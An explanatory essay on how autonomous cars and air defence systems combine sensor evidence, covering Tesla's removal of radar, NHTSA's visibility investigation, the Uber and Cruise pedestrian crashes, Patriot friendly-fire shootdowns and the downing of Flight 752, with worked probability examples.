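Sourav and Cheng (2024), in *Traded Control Transfer for Managing Real-Time Sensor Uncertainties in Autonomous Vehicle*, simulated a similar failure. Their car followed another, using a Kalman filter to combine radar and lidar measurements of the gap. For 11 seconds, fog distorted the lidar readings while the radar stayed accurate. The filter still gave weight to the bad lidar data, so the fused distance came out too short. The car slowed down needlessly, and the car behind got closer.

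Correlated errors can also have the opposite effect and keep a car from braking when it should. Rain, snow and fog can impair lidar as well as cameras, as Miller notes in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a history of the two approaches. Suppose that in fog the probability of an obstacle ahead is 1 in 50 and the cameras miss one obstacle in five. If they show a clear road, the probability of an obstacle falls to about 0.4%. With the costs from the earlier example, driving on has an expected cost of 2, so the car should brake. Now add a lidar that misses the same obstacles as the cameras. If the software assumes that the errors are independent, two clear readings reduce its estimate of the probability to about 0.08% and the expected cost to 0.4, and the car drives on. The actual probability is still about 0.4%, because the lidar has added no information.

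The theorem also requires that the decision-maker be able to ignore the evidence. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that, for a cautious decision-maker with only a range of probabilities, free information can have negative value if it can't be ignored. Tesla's early use of radar may have had a similar weakness. According to Miller, the radar was a separate stream with "hard overrides", so some of its readings could apparently overrule the rest of the system.

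An engineer may know only that a radar's error rate in dust is between 1% and 30%. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't hold for such imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing rules for acting on them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further exceptions. Information can do harm if the decision-maker's actions change how likely the states of the world are, or if other people respond to the decision-maker having it. For example, a driver who knows the car has radar might watch the road less carefully.

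Sensor readings also take time and money. At 108 km/h, a car travels 15 m in the half second that its software might spend waiting for more readings to settle a disagreement. By Miller's figures, a Waymo vehicle in 2019 may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000. Defenders of Good's principle, Wheeler writes, usually argue that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. That defence covers delay and expense, but not a wrong noise model, which is an error in the software's beliefs.

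Under Musk's argument, the most natural harm to expect is braking for obstacles that don't exist, since one mistaken sensor could trigger it. If disagreement between radar and cameras had been the main cause in Tesla's cars, this braking should have become less common after the company removed the radar. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which covers 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, suggests the opposite. Complaints began to climb in November 2021, and some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the switch to cameras. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

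NHTSA doesn't say that removing the radar caused the false braking, and publicity also drove up the number of complaints. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA found no crashes and closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. Evidently, a system that uses only cameras can also detect obstacles that aren't there, and the decline in reports suggests that better software can reduce these errors.

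### Waymo's case for several kinds of sensor

Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar because each works in some conditions where another fails. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" in August 2025. He showed videos in which lidar detected people about to step into the road before the cameras detected them, and the taxi stopped or steered around them. Waymo chose the videos, so they show that such cases happen but not how often.

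Miller's older example is Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 132-mile desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. When dust from the vehicle in front obscured its camera and lidar, its radar could still pick up metal obstacles. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, designed its robotaxi to run two systems in parallel, one with cameras and one with lidar and radar. Each can drive the car safely without the other.

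A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. That can be disastrous for an airliner or a lunar lander, but a car usually has the safer option of slowing down or stopping while the disagreement lasts. In dense fog in San Francisco, a Waymo taxi found a place to pull over and suspended its trip. Stopping doesn't require the software to know which sensor is right, but needless stops annoy passengers and can cause rear-end collisions.

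Tesla argues that cameras are enough for driving. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, argued in 2019 that people drive using their eyes and brains, and that signs, lights and markings are all made to be seen. He called lidar a crutch that gives a false sense of progress. Musk repeated the comparison with human drivers in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. If the comparison holds, a car can drive with cameras alone, but that doesn't mean a second kind of sensor would make it worse. Human drivers also have accidents in glare and fog.

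Radar doesn't guarantee safety either. In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas using Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system, drove into the sides of white trucks crossing Florida highways. Tesla still fitted radar to its cars at the time of both crashes, though Miller cites them as failures of vision. The Uber and Cruise cars that crashed also had radar, as well as lidar.

Overall crash figures from Waymo and Tesla don't settle the matter, because their cars drive on different roads and the companies count different events. Waymo reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Tesla reports about 2.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD, against 505,000 for an average US driver. Tesla's figure leaves out crashes that an attentive driver prevented, so it overstates how safe FSD would be on its own. Thirumalai himself said that the lack of comparable measures rules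 out a statistical comparison.

Miller gives more weight to Tesla's robotaxi trial in Austin, which had three crashes in roughly its first 7,000 miles. That is a poor start, but with only three crashes, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about one every 800 miles to one every 11,000. Even a precise crash rate wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because Waymo's software, maps and operating rules also differ from Tesla's. The best evidence would come from the same cars running similar software with and without radar. Tesla may have such data from 2021, and NHTSA has asked for it.

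### Judging cameras by their own images

When cameras show no vehicle ahead, either the road is empty or the cameras can't see what is on it. A radar echo can distinguish these cases. With cameras alone, the software needs a degradation detection system to find signs of trouble in the images themselves. These might include large overexposed patches, low contrast or lane markings that fade out unusually close to the car. Comparing several cameras helps if dirt covers one lens, but a low sun or fog can blind all the forward-facing cameras at once.

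With two kinds of sensor, the disagreement that Musk regards as a danger can serve as the warning. Sourav and Cheng's proposed remedy for their fogged lidar was to hand control to the driver whenever the lidar and radar differed too much. They averaged the difference z between the two distances over a short period and converted it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(z − 1)))

Handing over to the driver at a score of 0.5 removed about 81% of the loss of safe distance to the car behind, without involving the driver when there was no fog. The improvement fell to 10% at a score of 0.8 and reached 100% at 0.2, though at 0.2 the driver had to do far more of the driving. By the formula, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to average differences of 0.86, 1.00 and 1.14, so a small change in the limit greatly changes the result. The simulation also overstates the benefit, because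 the fog did not affect the simulated driver's vision.

A detector that uses only images faces the same trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms, and bad visibility is rare. Suppose it affects one minute of driving in 1,000. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others will produce about ten false alerts for every real one. Less intrusive alerts would annoy the driver less, but the real ones would be easier to miss.

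At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 93 m to stop, which the car covers in 3.4 seconds at that speed. If an alert comes one second before impact, the car hits the obstacle before the driver touches the brake. Software can react sooner than the driver by slowing the car as visibility drops, but only if it detects the drop.

### NHTSA's investigation

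On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that occurred after a Tesla entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In 2024 it had described the possible defect as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, describes it as a failure to detect that the system is degraded and to warn the driver.

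In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If a tracked vehicle vanishes from the images without turning off the road or changing lanes, software could treat that as a sign of failing cameras, but this check would not work for a vehicle it never detected.

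Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began removing radar in 2021. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result, since the update might not have prevented those three crashes and apparently would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

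These crashes don't show how often the detector fails, because NHTSA selected them after something had gone wrong. They leave out every case in which a timely alert prevented a crash. Crashes may also have been under-reported, since gaps in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying them consistently, according to NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

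Little of the underlying evidence is public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them and that hostile people could use them to smear its brand. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) sought the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents in the public file, nearly all fully redacted or containing redaction requests.

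### "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for 24 sets of information. One set includes messages, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

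The title "Radar Saves Us" suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the document's content isn't public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the title could be literal or ironic, or refer to a specific technical scenario. The title isn't evidence that Tesla considered removing radar a mistake. The letter also requests tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 switch, which may prove more informative.

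In the letter, NHTSA also requests a technical description of "direct photon-counting", the test results and a list of the cars that have it. Tesla presented the method in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the software uses raw readings from the camera sensor instead of a processed picture. This could help, because processing discards detail. For example, a faint outline may disappear when a sensor's 4,096 levels of brightness are reduced to 256 in the picture. But if the sun drives every pixel in an area to its maximum, the raw readings there are identical too, and no software can recover the outline from them.

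Fog and dust limit the benefit further. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose a dark car is just visible at 100 m, where its contrast has dropped to 2%. A system that could work with half that contrast would detect the car only about 18 m farther away. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, crash by crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection.

Several requests concern the driver, who is FSD's fallback. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks what Tesla has done to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. The letter quotes advertising that could make drivers less watchful, including a Tesla post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a Musk post saying it "can operate in all conditions".

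Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and false braking. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still open, and by early December NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a closure. On 4 December, the agency closed a separate Tesla case, a petition about sudden acceleration, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*.

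## Two self-driving car crashes in which software misread what it had sensed

A car with cameras, radar and lidar can still hit someone it has detected, because its software may misinterpret the readings. In March 2018 an Uber test car with all three kinds of sensor detected Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. In October 2023 a San Francisco robotaxi run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, which also had all three, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

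### Tempe, March 2018

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the Uber car approached at about 45 mph. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, with one operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's final report gives the label and path that the software assigned to Herzberg at each moment:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
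|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
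| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The car recorded no sensor failure. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that came with its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it had no speed for Herzberg and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It lost even the radar's first estimate of her speed after 0.4 seconds, when the lidar detected her as a new object.

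Speed is hard to measure without a record of earlier positions. Suppose a lidar locates a person with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Her speed, calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart, has a standard deviation of 1.4 m/s, which is as large as walking speed. If the positions are a second apart, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 m/s, small enough to show clearly that she is walking across the road.

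The lost history doesn't fully explain the wrong predictions. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed on "bicycle", so the software had up to a second of history, yet it still predicted that she would move along the next lane like a cyclist riding with the traffic. It assigned no goal to people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and it never labelled her one. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

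The label "other" was the most dangerous. The software gave it to objects it couldn't identify, yet it treated those objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would probably have given the car enough time to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 48 m from Herzberg, and it could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding Uber's braking limits.

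### A one-second wait before hard braking

When the software finally recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it didn't brake. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², about 70% of gravity, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard again and looked for a way around it. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber called this rule action suppression.

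If the hazard was still there after the wait, the software braked hard only if it could prevent the crash within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have softened the impact. In Tempe the wait ended 0.2 seconds before the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber's rule built distrust of the system's own perception into the design. A Kalman filter's gate tests a single reading, whereas Uber's rule delayed action on a conclusion the software had drawn from all its sensors. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable, given the risk of rear-end collisions. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times, though the NTSB doesn't report how often false alarms occurred or link those collisions to them.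 More recently, NHTSA investigated needless hard braking by Zoox's robotaxis. It found that the cars had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and that three of these collisions caused injuries.

Waiting before reacting works well against errors that vanish quickly. Suppose the software checks a hazard ten times a second, and each check has an even chance of clearing a false alarm. After 0.3 seconds one false alarm in eight remains, and after a full second about one in a thousand. Most of the benefit comes in the first few tenths of a second, but the car keeps moving throughout the wait and at 43 mph travels 19 m in a full second.

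Even if the car in Tempe had braked at once instead of waiting, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph, according to a simple calculation from its recorded speeds. It was about 22 m from her when the wait began, and under Uber's limit the braking force took about a second to build up. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph, which is far more survivable.

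The software also relied on the operator during the wait, but it did not alert her when the wait began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in software still under development, but it criticised combining this with the rule against braking to soften a crash, because the combination left the car with fewer protections if the operator failed.

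Uber's software also allowed for false alarms but not for wrong predictions that the road was clear. A label that keeps changing is a sign that the software hasn't reliably identified what is ahead, but no rule made the car slow down when this happened.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have served as a separate check, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

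Uber changed most of this before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard without the wait, even when that could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car carried two operators. Uber reran the Tempe data through the new software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold on faster roads.

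### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise (2024) hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyse its crash, and released the analysis in a regulatory filing with many passages blacked out. On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in the lane next to the Cruise car and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The software had tracked her correctly for over half a minute, but it began to lose track of her within a second of the Nissan's impact. The car braked 0.25 seconds before hitting her because the software detected something in the space ahead. The car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

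The software then had to decide whether to stay put or pull over, which depended on what the car had hit and where. The software was unsure how to label what the car had hit, but this did no harm at this stage because it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. However, it got the location wrong because it located impacts using its tracks of nearby objects from the moment before, which relied on lidar. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of almost all of the woman except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

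The software treated the collision as a side impact, which it counted as less severe than a frontal collision with a pedestrian, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of staying where it was. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for a place to stop further on. The car set off again about 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 ft, at up to 7.7 mph, adding to her injuries.

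Several pieces of evidence already pointed to someone under or in front of the car before it moved off:

- The software had braked for an object straight ahead.
- The front wheel had ridden over something 0.23 seconds after the impact, triggering the anti-lock brakes.
- The left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs at some point while she was under the car, but never labelled or tracked them.
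- Less than five seconds earlier, the software had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away, and a camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) calls this last failure the "vanishing pedestrian". People don't disappear when a car hits them, so losing track of the pedestrian should have made the software more cautious about moving.

As the car pulled over, its left front wheel spun against the woman's body, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The software wrongly attributed the mismatch to a problem with the car's own ability to drive, but it responded correctly by stopping the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 ft.

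Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman argues that the car had time to stop, and Exponent's own figures support him. When the Nissan hit the woman, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph and was more than 20 m from the place where it would hit her. It could have stopped from that speed in about 5 m. Exponent's conclusion is more plausible for human drivers, who often need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

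In Tempe, the sensors worked and only the interpretation failed. The software detected Herzberg early and tracked her until the impact. In San Francisco, the lidar's view was also mostly blocked at the critical moment. Data from the cameras and wheels, along with the software's record of the previous few seconds, still gave reason to doubt that the impact was from the side, but the collision software had no way to take that doubt into account.

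### When waiting is safe

Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have waited for its remote operators, who connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. The car had already stopped, so a short wait would have done little more than block a lane. Waiting made things worse in Tempe because Uber's car spent its one-second wait driving towards Herzberg at over 40 mph.

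Dragging someone under a car is far worse than causing a few minutes of congestion. Cruise did have some reason to avoid blocking lanes, because its robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for getting stranded in traffic.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered all 950 of its driverless systems and described a software update that would have kept the car still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that without the update, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, together they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) states that by the time the regulator closed its investigation, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

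### Keeping several explanations open

Both systems settled on one interpretation at a time and acted as though it were certain. A system can instead give each possible interpretation a probability, as in the earlier example of the radar alarm. It can then use an object's history when the object's label is in doubt, because the way something moves is evidence of what it is.

Suppose the software's first look at an object suggests a 50% chance of a vehicle, 40% of a bicycle and 10% of a pedestrian. It then measures the object moving sideways across the lane at walking speed. Suppose 1% of vehicles in that position would move like this, 5% of bicycles and 50% of pedestrians. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives:

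| Label | Before measuring the movement | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 50% | 7% |
| Bicycle | 40% | 27% |
| Pedestrian | 10% | 67% |

The least likely label has become the most likely. Uber's rule did the reverse and discarded the object's past movement whenever its label changed.

As with the radar alarm, the car needn't wait until the dangerous explanation is the most likely one. If the Uber car had begun to slow gently, at 2 m/s², 3.9 seconds before impact, it would have been about 27 m from Herzberg when the software recognised the danger. It could then have stopped in about 20 m within its old limits, and since that would not have counted as an emergency, the one-second wait would not have applied. Slowing gently also does much less harm than hard braking when the alarm is false, so the software can do it on weaker evidence, though if it did so for every faint possibility, the car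 would travel very slowly.

Prediction software still typically uses only the most likely label for each object, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of research on forecasting how road users will move. This causes errors when two kinds of object look alike, such as bicycles and motorcycles. The survey describes a method called HAICU that gives the prediction software the probabilities of all the labels, which improves forecasts when the labels are uncertain. Another method, MTP, keeps several possible tracks for each object and combines them, in case the software has confused one object with another between frames. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) examines the next step, passing uncertainty about labels on to the software that plans the car's route. These are research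 methods, and cars in service may work differently.

A more recent incident suggests that software can still lose track of a person close to the car. On 8 May 2025, someone on an electric scooter ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi at a San Francisco intersection and fell beside it, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. The robotaxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that in rare cases a stopped or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive on. Assigning probabilities to different labels doesn't help if the software drops the object altogether. The software also needs a rule that a person it has just detected is still there until a sensor shows the space to be empty. Zoox has a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its remote staff,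 so they can review a collision even if the main software has lost track of the person involved.

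## Air defence systems that took friendly or civilian aircraft for threats

An air defence crew has to identify objects too far away to see. Radar measures an object's position, height and speed, but doesn't show whose it is. Crews and their software work that out from the way the object flies, whether it answers a coded radio query, and what other units report. All three methods failed in March 2003, when the crew of a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing the pilot and navigator.

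Software or faulty equipment contributed to the mistake in each of the cases that investigators have explained, but a person decided to fire.

### A jet that matched a missile's profile

The Patriot system combines a ground radar, computers and interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. They had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

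The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 ft. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so.

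The software had chosen the symbol. It classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An anti-radiation missile flies towards the radar it is attacking, usually fast and on a downward path, and a jet descending towards the battery can do the same. The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria identify more real missiles, including unfamiliar ones, but also misclassify more aircraft as missiles.

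The crew decided to launch, and the launch complied with their rules for self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US investigation reached the same conclusion. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". With that training and one minute to decide, the crew had little basis for questioning the software's classification.

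Several other checks could have identified the Tornado:

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF query (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault |
| Unencrypted IFF query (Mode 1), which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used | The battery didn't have the codes loaded |
| Reports from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
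| The Tornado's later movements | The crew fired before its flight path changed |
| Routes that avoided the Patriots | The planners had not allowed for the batteries' positions |

The two IFF modes probably gave less protection than two separate checks would. The board thought a loss of power to the Tornado's IFF system most likely caused the fault. If that disabled the whole system, the jet would not have answered a Mode 1 query either, so the missing Mode 1 codes made no difference. They would have mattered only if the fault affected Mode 4 alone. Reports from other units were a better check because they didn't depend on the Tornado's transponder. The board thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the traffic.

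Nobody had noticed the fault. The ground crew tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and it passed. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during its mission. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but some power failures produced no cockpit warning. The crew could follow the procedures for returning with a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command afterwards recommended a warning that covers every type of failure, and a test query to every aircraft after take-off.

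The board also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The published summary doesn't estimate how long that would have taken. Waiting is riskier for a battery than for a stationary robotaxi, since a real missile would keep coming. Switching off the radar might make an anti-radiation missile lose its target, but it would also have left the battery unable to detect the ballistic missiles it was there to stop.

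### Millions of chances to make a mistake

The Tornado was one of two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in the war. The other was a US F/A-18, which the system classified as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died. A US aircraft also misidentified a Patriot battery as an enemy missile site and fired on it.

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and there were about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had tracked every flight, they would have had about 2.5 million encounters, and the two shootdowns would be one mistake in more than a million. The true number of encounters was lower, but the Defense Science Board also puts the possible observations in the millions. Even a very reliable system can therefore be expected to kill friendly crews in a large air war. The board recommended extra protection that doesn't depend on identifying each aircraft correctly, such as safe corridors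 for returning jets.

The panel did not regard the failures as bad luck. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. It also found that the links between Patriots, radar aircraft and warships were missing or weak, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The armed forces tended to assume that these systems routinely shared their data and matched up their tracks.

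The panel wanted operators to have more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to support them. More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, since the operators already made the final decision. They needed better information, and training that gave them reason to doubt the symbol on their screen.

### What a missing IFF reply proves

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy can't easily produce one, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder, the wrong codes or a switch in the wrong position, or its wings may block the signal. Civilian airliners don't reply either, because they have no military codes.

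The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose 4% of friendly aircraft have a dead transponder and the rest miss one query in a hundred, so about 5% of queries to friendly aircraft go unanswered. Suppose also that an enemy fakes a valid reply once in 10,000 attempts. Then:

- A reply is about 9,500 times as likely from a friend as from an enemy (0.95 / 0.0001).
- Silence is about 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend (1 / 0.05).

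A factor of 20 is useful evidence, but it has to be weighed against the number of friendly aircraft flying. The Defense Science Board counted over 4,000 coalition flights for each ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged. At that ratio, if 5% of friendly flights were silent, there would be about 200 silent friendly flights for every missile. The system therefore also has to use the flight profile to tell missiles from aircraft, and the Patriot's criteria were too broad to do this reliably.

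Repeating the query doesn't help much. If missed replies were independent, three in a row would be about 8,000 times as likely from an enemy as from a friendly aircraft. But a broken transponder misses every query, so in this example the factor rises only from 20 to 25. Software or a crew that treated the three silences as independent evidence would be far too confident that the aircraft was hostile.

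The Patriot software had already used the lack of an IFF reply in choosing the missile symbol, so anyone who then took the missing reply as confirmation of the symbol would be counting the same evidence twice. The published findings don't cover whether the crew reasoned this way, but nothing in the procedure seems to have prevented it.

Crews may understandably treat silence as stronger evidence than it is, because they could die if they hesitate and the threat is real. A small probability of great harm can justify acting, as it did for the car that braked on a doubtful radar alarm. But needless braking does little harm, whereas a mistaken missile launch can kill everyone aboard the target.

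### A launcher facing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, a Tor-M1 mobile launcher operated by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles that hit Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people aboard died, including 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents of Canada (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021, *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*).

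That July, Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the launcher's crew had moved it to a new position near Tehran and failed to realign its radar with north, leaving a "107-degree error", as DW reported. Iran's final report in March 2021 put the error at 105 degrees. The crew therefore believed the airliner was approaching from roughly the southwest, not from the airport. Janes noted that the authority's report gave the false direction as 52° in the text and 56° on the map.

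An error of this kind is hard to detect from the radar data alone. The radar still measures distance, height and speed correctly, and it turns every object's direction by the same angle. Tracks remain smooth and consistent with one another. But at a distance d, a misalignment of angle θ shifts an object's apparent position by

2d × sin(θ/2)

An aircraft 20 km away would thus appear about 32 km from its true position. Voting among several objects on the same display wouldn't expose the error, because they would all have shifted together.

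Comparing the radar with an independent reference could expose the error immediately. A single airliner at a known position would be enough, because the difference between its true and displayed bearings is the misalignment. A second radar or a landmark would also work. Tehran's airport was a good reference because aircraft that had just taken off would appear on the radar to come from a place with no runway.

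Iran's military had other information that correctly identified Flight 752. Air traffic control had sent the flight plan to the air defence coordination centre, and the military had cleared the plane to leave, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). The false bearing made the airliner look suspicious, and by Iran's account the operator reported it to his command as a threat but never got an answer. The rules required him to have the target verified and get approval before firing, so by that account he fired without permission.

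Canada rejected this account as incomplete. Its report *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) agrees that the launcher was probably misaligned and the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. But it concludes that his commanders very likely missed many chances to notice and correct the misalignment. According to SooToday's *Reckless acts and omissions by Iran caused deadly Flight 752 crash*, the government said the misalignment "in no way absolves Iran" and blamed numerous failures of command and control.

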